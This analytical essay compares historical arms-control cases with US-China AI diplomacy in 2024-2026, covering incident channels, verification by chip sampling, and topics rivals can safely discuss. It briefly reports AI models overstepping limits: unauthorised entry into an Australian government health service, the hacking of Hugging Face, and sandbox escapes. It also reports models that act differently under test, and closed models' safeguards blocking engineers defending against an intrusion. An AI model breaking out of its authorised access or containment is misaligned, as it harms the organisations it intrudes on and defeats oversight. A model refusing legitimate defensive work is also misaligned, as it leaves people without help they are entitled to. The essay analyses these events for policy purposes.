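Rivals can also reduce a danger by sharing knowledge instead of limiting weapons. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from exploding until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because it feared that an allied soldier or a thief might use a weapon. A Soviet officer acting without orders could have been just as dangerous to Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech, and American scientists discussed it with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, which were private East–West meetings.

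Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied such decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He found that the complexity of the technology strongly affects how much one rival can teach another. The basic idea of a lock in the firing circuit was simple enough to explain in a lecture, and Soviet engineers could build their own version without learning anything about American warheads. Later locks sat deep inside the weapon and worked with its other parts, so an engineer could hardly explain how to install one without discussing how the warhead was built.

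This helps to explain why the United States treated China differently, with the Clinton administration declining to share the locks in the 1990s. The Bush administration later withheld them from Pakistan for much the same reason, but paid for fences, detectors and training there. American laboratories went much further with Russia after the Cold War, working alongside Russian laboratories for years to guard and count stocks of plutonium and uranium. This gave the scientists time to get to know each other and learn which questions to avoid.

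American and Chinese experts cooperated on subjects further from weapon design. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States led in nuclear science, power, safety and security, and that China came late to all of them and was eager to learn. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory when its exchanges with Chinese laboratories began in the 1990s. The exchanges stopped in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The two governments later resumed work on nuclear security and in 2016 opened a training centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed the official side of this work, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI held an unofficial "Track 2" meeting at the centre in July 2026 to keep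 the experts talking.

These exchanges needed no verification, since a country that receives a better lock has its own reasons to use it. But safety advice may also help a rival build better weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the nuclear locks that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, and that it may be safer to discuss incident reports and risk management than technical details. It is hard to show that such help prevented an accident. Soviet engineers might have developed locks anyway, because the Kremlin itself feared disobedient officers.

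### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons. His advisers thought that germs were unreliable on a battlefield and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. They also saw no advantage in showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The American decision opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned their development, production and stockpiling. The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

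Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government greatly expanded its weapons programme. It created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth and said so in 1980, but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the scale of the work. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

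Vaynman and Volpe place only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, in their worst category for arms control, and its history fits their theory. A fermenter that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax, and other states can't tell which it is growing from satellite images or from spies outside the fence.

Historians are less sure why Moscow cheated. Soviet generals may have seen a chance to get ahead. Raymond Garthoff, a former arms negotiator, later argued that the United States shared some of the blame because American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret American programme. If Soviet leaders believed those reports, they may have thought they were only keeping up. Such deception can make a spiral worse while the official dialogue looks healthy.

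The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually slow to confront cheating because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after opponents have stopped. Its paper also revives Colin Gray's argument that arms control must fail, since hostile states won't limit weapons they consider critical. The biological case supports much of this. The United States stayed in the convention and continued other arms talks. But it had given up its own biological weapons because it didn't want them. The Soviet violation therefore did not tempt it to rebuild them, and it would have gained little by leaving.

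Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, after the secret Soviet weapons programme, Biopreparat, had become public. Although the Soviet Union had deceived it, the United States was unenthusiastic and rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets of biological defence and the drug industry.

### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed at a World Health Organization meeting in Minneapolis that the world eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had recently returned to the organisation. It had eliminated the disease at home but kept having to deal with cases from abroad. The WHO adopted the plan the next year but gave it little money until 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year.

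Donald Henderson, an American, ran the enlarged smallpox campaign. The Soviet Union gave well over a billion doses of vaccine, much of it freeze-dried to survive the heat. The United States paid for a large programme in West and Central Africa. Health workers stopped trying to vaccinate everyone and learned to find each outbreak quickly and vaccinate the people around it. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. From 1967 the campaign cost about $300 million, roughly twice what the United States alone had been spending a year on smallpox vaccination and quarantine.

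Few of the usual obstacles applied. Every case that one side prevented made the other safer, and neither could gain an advantage by doing less. Outside experts could search villages for the disease without learning anything of military value. The balance of power hardly mattered to the campaign, which continued through the Vietnam War and the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

But cooperation on smallpox did not make the Soviet Union more trustworthy elsewhere. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, Soviet military scientists were developing smallpox as a weapon in the same years, using a strain that a Soviet team brought back from India in 1967. A country that has stopped vaccinating is more vulnerable to such a weapon. Alibek's estimates of the amounts are hard to check, but few experts doubt that the work took place.

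### The promise not to steal trade secrets

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying, such as the recent theft of some 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials blamed on China. It limited behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend, rather than the possession of hacking tools.

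The United States had been pressing China for more than a year. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and on the firms that profited from their work. At the end of August newspapers reported that sanctions on Chinese companies were nearly ready. Less than two weeks later Meng Jianzhu, China's head of domestic security, arrived in Washington for four days of talks, and the two sides settled the terms before Xi's visit.

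Private security companies did most of the checking. FireEye, an American firm, tracked 72 hacker groups it believed worked from China. It counted about 60 active break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016, but most of the fall came before the agreement, starting in mid-2014. FireEye thought the causes included the American charges, Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against officials who used state resources to earn money on the side. The hackers had also become harder to detect, so part of the decline may reflect break-ins that FireEye missed. CrowdStrike, another security firm, reported that hackers tried to break into an American company the day after the announcement.

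In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with working for China's Ministry of State Security and breaking into more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. Part of that campaign took place while the agreement was supposed to be working. Relations had worsened by then, and the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly because of technology theft. American officials thought the renewed theft justified the pressure. Chinese officials, who denied the theft, may have felt they no longer had much to lose.

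The agreement was also hard to police because a break-in for military intelligence looks much like one for commercial gain. Investigators can tell them apart only if they learn who received the stolen files. Even then, a company that makes airliners and fighter jets may use the same file for both.

### What made agreement possible

| Case | Shared danger | Balance of power | Means of checking | Result |
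|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic arms race | American monopoly | International ownership and inspection | No agreement |
| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout | American lead in warheads | Each side's own instruments | Largely kept, but testing went on underground |
| Nuclear safety sharing, from 1962 | Accidental or unauthorised use | American lead in know-how | None needed | General ideas shared, later locks withheld |
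| Biological weapons, 1972 | Disease as a weapon | Near parity in long-range missiles | None | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
| Smallpox, from 1958 | Disease | Of little importance | Health workers' searches | Eradication |
| Cyber theft, 2015 | Mostly an American loss | American economic leverage | Victims and security firms | A decline that began earlier, then a relapse |

Agreements lasted when each side could detect violations itself, as with the test ban, or had no reason to commit them, as with smallpox. The Biological Weapons Convention met neither condition for the Soviet Union, and a shared horror of germ warfare did not make up for that. The Americans could detect many violations of the cyber agreement, but China gained from theft and had little reason to stop except the threat of punishment.

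The agreements that worked were narrower than their supporters had wanted, and they left much of the danger in place. Kennedy would have preferred a complete test ban, but the partial one still stopped most fallout. Oppenheimer's group thought only international ownership would be safe, but the Baruch Plan, which drew on the group's proposals, achieved nothing.

The political conditions an agreement needs are less clear. Naomi Egel and Jane Vaynman found in a 2021 War on the Rocks article that states have reached arms control agreements in both tense and calm periods, so rivals need not wait for better relations. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that a change of leader or unrest at home can create uncertainty that makes an agreement possible. Gorbachev's acceptance of missile inspections fits that argument, but the 1963 treaty fits it less easily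 because the same two leaders had failed to agree a year earlier.

The cases also don't settle whether strength makes a rival negotiate seriously. An American monopoly on the bomb did not persuade Stalin to reach an agreement, and a large American lead did not persuade Khrushchev until after the Cuban missile crisis. In nuclear safety, the American lead drew China in because China wanted to learn. The 2015 agreement is the best evidence for strength as leverage, since Meng's sudden trip is hard to explain without the threat of sanctions. But Obama was asking for much less than Baruch, whose plan would have required Stalin to give up the bomb. Xi only had to promise to stop stealing for companies, and could keep all his military secrets and hackers.

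## Talks between the United States and China about AI

By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, AI should be among the hardest technologies to limit. A model that helps a chemist can also help a bomb maker, and companies and armed forces use the same models for many other things. American and Chinese officials have so far pursued more modest goals than a limit, discussing warnings about accidents, testing methods, and who should give the order to use force. Private experts began these conversations several years before the governments did.

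### Private talks, 2019 to 2024

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing started a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. John Allen, a retired American general who then ran Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it. Their groups discussed which targets AI weapons should never attack, how much human supervision such weapons need, and what international rules might follow. In 2024 they published a shared glossary of AI terms.

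Companies joined in later. In January 2024, the Financial Times reported that staff from the North American AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. In March 2024, a group of leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI systems. They wrote that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers.

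It is hard to show that any of this changed a government's mind. The Soviet scientists who talked to Western colleagues in the 1980s had a leader willing to listen, and historians could later trace their advice. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows who reads the reports from Tsinghua. But the private talks produced a list of subjects that experts from both countries could discuss without quarrelling, and several of those subjects later appeared on the official agenda.

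### Geneva and Lima

The two governments described their main exchanges on AI as follows.

| Exchange | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Discussed safety and risk management, and raised Chinese misuse of AI | Objected sternly to American restrictions, and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
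| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents | An AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should always remain under human control |

At their California summit in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold the Geneva meeting. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. The Americans mainly wanted to talk about the risks of the most advanced systems, and the Chinese about China's access to chips. The two governments never held a second meeting in this format. They supported each other's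 AI resolutions at the United Nations in 2024, but the resolutions did not require either government to change what it was doing.

At their last meeting, during a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022, and American officials had been pressing China and Russia to match it. Xi gave up little by agreeing, since no government had said it wanted to let a computer launch nuclear weapons, and nobody can check whether the promise is kept. The promise also covers only the decision itself. AI may still sort the warnings that reach a president in the minutes before that decision, and a false warning could do as much harm as a machine with the authority to launch.

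Still, this is the only point in the table on which the two published accounts match in both substance and wording. Reaching it took a year of preparation, and by then the US president had two months left in office.

### From Beijing to the White House, 2026

Official talks resumed under Donald Trump with different people in charge. During the Beijing summit of May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models from hostile non-state groups (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, so this was a sensible place to start.

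Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit in September and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). That description leaves out the earlier meeting in Geneva, which suggests that little had survived from it. Economic officials had also taken over from diplomats and security staff. Because Bessent and He also negotiate about tariffs and minerals, they can more easily strike a bargain across subjects, but a trade quarrel can also more easily interrupt the AI talks.

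Trump and Xi described their aims differently in public. On the morning of 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg notes that speakers at the UN Security Council had used almost the same words the day before. Xi could therefore present China as the responsible power without giving anything up, and Trump could tell American companies that no new rules were coming.

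The White House published the results late the next evening in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In it, the administration announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses the ordinary term, AI, throughout. The difference matters little if both sides mean all AI, but it would matter more if an American official later argued that a minor system was not "super intelligence", or if Beijing thought the name limited the talks to future machines.

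Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also set a limit, writing in a passage quoted by Stan that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The two governments could agree to talk partly because they put off the question of who should write the world's rules.

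### The November exchange

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that in the talks the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary of the agreement did not list those subjects.

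Neither government had announced a separate November session by early December. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the meeting itself may have been the promised exchange. If so, the presidents had only a few minutes to discuss AI, and the subject needs engineers. In October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of Brookings had both hoped that the November talks would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

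After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, and the same day he told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed strong regulation of AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The declaration that the two men signed with Vladimir Putin that day covers nuclear risks, oil and the International Criminal Court, but does not mention AI (full text in Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

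Bessent announced the military understanding on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports three versions of it from that interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved.

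These versions would have very different effects. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without an order, because a sailor would be too slow. The widest version would forbid this. The narrowest would let a general approve an operation and leave every later choice of target to machines. A person with only two seconds to press "approve" could also count as involved.

The United States and China could each accept Bessent's narrowest version without changing any of their weapons. The American armed forces already work under a directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that allows considerable automation. China has said for years that it favours a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines them as weapons that nobody can switch off and that change their own behaviour, so hardly any real weapon would qualify. Both countries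 also declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain in February 2026.

The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention military decisions or the incident channel. Xi's phrase is broad enough to include military decisions, so the two accounts do not contradict each other. But the wider promise of 2026 depends on one American official's memory of a conversation, whereas both governments had put the 2024 nuclear promise in writing. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the wider promise would work.

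Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A one-sentence joint statement there on the military use of AI would matter more than Bessent's interview, even if the two leaders promised less than he did.

### What an incident channel has to settle

In these talks, an incident channel is an agreed line for warning the other government about a serious AI accident or malfunction. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some have likened the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Officials who run an AI channel may first have to work out whether there is a crisis, whereas the leaders who used the 1963 hotline already knew they were in one.

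| To be settled | What the governments have said in public |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | A "serious" one involving a country's own models, in Bessent's words, with no threshold |
| Who sends and answers alerts | Nothing |
| What an alert discloses | Only that the warning should be swift |
| What happens after an alert | Nothing |

Two events from 2026 show why it is difficult to set a threshold for reporting incidents. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. That summer OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the Australian system had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to report under a threshold based on damage. Under one based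 on unauthorised entry into a foreign government's computers, Washington should have called Beijing at once, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that the intrusion happened during a training exercise.

A low threshold would produce many alerts, and a rival would learn something from each one about the weaknesses of the sender's AI. But a high threshold would exclude ambiguous cases, which are the most likely to look like an attack.

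The channel as Bessent describes it would require more of Washington than of Beijing. A government can warn about its own country's models only if somebody there knows what those models are doing. American companies run most of their best models on their own computers and can monitor them. Many Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download, and then cannot see how they are used. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might learn of it from the news. The imbalance would remain unless the two sides also agreed to pass on what they learn about misuse.

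A twelve-hour wait for an answer, like the one after the aircraft collision of 2001, would be far too long, since an AI system can do a great deal in that time. Engineers on duty could exchange facts quickly but could not promise that their government would not attack. A minister could make that promise but might first have to be woken up and have the technology explained. A workable channel probably needs both, with the engineers free to send a first notice without asking permission.

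Whether an alert should be believed depends on its contents. Suppose a Chinese power company finds an American AI model in its network, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington sent it deliberately. After a real accident, Washington would send an alert 90 per cent of the time. If it had sent the model deliberately, it might still claim an accident 60 per cent of the time, to avoid retaliation. An alert would then lower Beijing's suspicion only from 30 to 22 per cent, because Washington would often send one in either case.

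If both sides expect an alert to include the details the victim needs to shut the model out, an attacker would ruin its own operation by sending them, so it might do so only 10 per cent of the time. Beijing's suspicion after an alert would then fall below 5 per cent. A useful alert can be quite narrow, because it need not include model weights or any account of how the developer trained the system. This fits the "selective sharing" that Chan suggested, in which the two sides begin with limited information, some of it already public, and add to it over time.

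With the same numbers, Beijing's suspicion rises from 30 to 79 per cent if it has come to expect a detailed alert after an accident and none arrives. But Washington may be silent only because the company has not noticed the escape or is still asking its lawyers. A channel between governments therefore depends on quick reporting inside each country. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, gave developers 15 days to report most serious incidents to the state, which is far too long for this purpose, or one day if lives were in immediate danger.

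Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the two countries share neither criteria for giving notice nor an understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. EconoTimes confirms that public statements leave both matters open. Officials might have settled more in private. If so, keeping the thresholds secret could be reasonable, for the same reason that the naval negotiators of 1972 avoided fixed distances. That reason does not justify leaving the companies that would have to report incidents without instructions.

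### What rivals can safely discuss

In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Saad Siddiqui, Jeffrey Ding and colleagues looked for common ground by comparing more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in the original languages. They noted which risks each side named and which remedies it favoured, and found strong or moderate overlap on the transparency of algorithms, the reliability of systems, the need to consult many kinds of people, and the use of AI to improve safety.

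The study is useful for planning a first meeting, because an official can raise a subject on which the documents overlap without departing from published policy. It can't show how much either government would concede. In one document, "transparency" may mean telling users why an app recommended a video, while in another it may mean telling a regulator how a model works. The overlap also tends to be greatest where the military stakes are low.

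*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and colleagues, examines whether working together on each kind of research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that research on verification and shared protocols, such as common procedures for safe development, looked suitable for cooperation.

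The subjects on Bessent's list vary by this standard. A general procedure for testing a model before release is much like the idea of a lock on a nuclear weapon, which an American official could describe in a public speech. The test questions are closer to the later locks. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon reveals which steps its writers consider hardest, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass them.

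At the Brookings event, Sheehan proposed two subjects that reveal less. Engineers could compare ways to build a sandbox, a sealed computer environment that a model should be unable to escape. They could also compare ways to test systems that behave differently once they recognise a test. Neither makes a model more capable, and after the escapes of 2026 each country would want the other's sandboxes to hold. But better control also makes it easier to use a powerful system, including for military purposes, so even this help carries some risk.

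James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told the same audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines. Sheehan also had modest hopes for the near term, expecting something "short of cooperation".

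### Could anyone check an agreement?

If the two governments wanted to limit AI development, for example by banning the training of models above a certain size without safety tests, they would need a way to verify compliance. Most proposals start with the chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of them and they are easier to count than software. Yonadav Shavit set out one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

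1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps records of every large training run.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check that the fingerprints match the declared runs.
4. Governments track the sale of chips, so that nobody can build up a large hidden stock.

The sample can be small. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used for the run. They would not need to read the model, which would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. But sampling can't find undeclared chips, so the scheme depends on the last step.

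Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere expanded the idea in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through programmes that protect whistleblowers. A cheater who defeated one layer would still have to get past the others. They found that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI this way, but some of the technology does not exist yet and other parts have not been tested against a determined opponent.

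Some of that work could go ahead without a treaty. A monitoring device is useful only if both sides trust it, so American and Chinese engineers have a reason to look for flaws in the same prototype. If the governments wait to start until they want a limit, the equipment inspectors need may still be years away, whereas the negotiators who discussed a nuclear test ban in 1958 at least had seismometers.

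None of these methods would reveal whether a human approved an air strike. A captain can see when a rival's ship comes too close, but an American officer watching a Chinese drone attack can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Neither government will ever be able to check whether the other is following the military understanding from Shenzhen, so its main value is as a statement of what both would be ashamed to admit doing.

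### Did American strength bring China to the table?

In May, Bessent credited the American lead in AI for the talks. In November, he also called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. Whether the lead brought about the talks needs to be tested separately from whether it protects against such models.

Talks between the two governments advanced as China caught up in AI, whereas China should have become less willing to talk if the American lead had been its reason for talking. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models scored about 15 per cent below their American rivals early in 2026, 9 per cent below in May and 3 per cent below after a September release by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Over the same months the two governments went from a promised protocol to an agreed dialogue and channel. In 2024, when the gap was wider,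 they held one meeting in Geneva, with no follow-up.

This doesn't refute Bessent. Benchmark scores bunch together near the top of the scale, so a small gap in scores may hide a large gap in what the models can do. Trump and Xi also got on better in 2026 than Biden and Xi had. The escapes of that summer worried both governments, but that supports shared fear as the cause. Bessent also suggests that China would not hold the same discussions if it were as far ahead. That may well be true, and it would be equally true of the United States, because a state with a long lead has less need of an agreement, as Britain found in 1912.

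The claim about defence is partly right. American companies with better models can find flaws in their own software before attackers do, but a national lead in AI doesn't protect a company that can't use those models when it needs them. When Hugging Face's engineers tried to use closed American models against the intrusion, the models' safeguards blocked them, according to the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue. They used an open Chinese model instead.

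A lead may have another benefit, similar to the theoretical case for security, because a developer that is well ahead can slow down without losing its place. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. As the gap narrows, a side that slows down alone is more likely to fall behind, so a joint arrangement becomes more attractive. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University doubted that this would be enough. She told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

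### Chips as a bargaining tool

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said a few weeks earlier that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Trump later allowed some sales. By November 2026 the H200, a second-tier product of the American chipmaker Nvidia, was the best chip China could buy under licence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

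Supporters of the controls see them as leverage, since China should be willing to make concessions to get the chips. Loosening the controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

Washington has used its chip controls as leverage with China, but to get minerals rather than agreements on AI safety. When it let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, to China in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of an arrangement on rare earth magnets. Later that year China, which also had leverage, threatened much wider controls on rare earths, which American factories need, and the two sides suspended several of their restrictions for a year. No American official has publicly offered chips in return for a safety test or an inspection. Nixon's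 missile defences became useful in 1972 because he was willing to trade them, but controls meant to keep a lead are hard to trade without giving up the lead.

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold China back. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, China opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. Fu Ying told a meeting in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between the two countries were hurting efforts to manage AI's risks. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned the Security Council in September 2026 that measures in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

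The complaint has a serious argument behind it. If Beijing believes that Washington wants to keep China behind permanently, it will see a limit on advanced AI as a way to do that. American assurances can't remove this fear, because a later president could use the lead however they liked. China would then do better to refuse limits until it has caught up, which is roughly what Stalin did with the atomic bomb.

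The events of November fit neither side's prediction very well. The new controls did not stop Xi from receiving Trump warmly, with a brief hug and some hand-holding (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), which counts against the view that controls make dialogue impossible. But the meeting produced no published progress on the channel, and China agreed to nothing it had refused before. The tightening may have made Beijing less forthcoming, but it is just as possible that Xi had already decided to offer only general words.

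Bessent also said that China had placed few orders for the H200 while it tried to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If China is willing to go without the best chips it can legally buy, the offer of a slightly better one is worth less than in 2024. The controls may still slow China down, but they will become less and less useful in negotiations. They also affect verification, because nearly all the most advanced chips have come from a few companies that the United States and its allies can watch, and chips that China designs and makes itself are harder for outsiders to count.

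### Buying time and giving away secrets

Critics such as Gallagher worry that talks delay needed measures, as in 2023. That did not happen on AI in November 2026, when Washington announced its new chip rules just before the summit. Bessent and Lutnick had disagreed over how strict the rules should be, but Bessent later played this down, saying everyone was following Trump's instructions.

Delay also helps whichever side is gaining ground, whether or not the two governments are talking. If the Bloomberg figures are roughly right, China was gaining ground for most of 2026. A government that wanted to stop its rival from catching up or pulling ahead would have to rely on chips, security and its own research, and talks about incident reports don't affect any of these. The critics would have a stronger case if Washington agreed to freeze its controls during the talks.

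The fear of leaks has a precedent in the nuclear laboratory exchanges that ended in 1999 amid accusations of spying. But in AI, a rival has easier ways to learn than through talks. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to ask its models millions of questions, and had trained their own models on the answers. Officials who describe their testing procedures at a meeting give away very little by comparison. The risk would grow if the talks covered test questions or details of how a developer secures its models, but the American side could reasonably leave both out.

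Chinese officials also have reasons to be careful about reporting AI incidents, since an honest account would show Washington where Chinese models are weak and which of them run on smuggled chips. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a state that is weaker than it looks has the most to fear from openness, so China may become more willing to share this information as it catches up.
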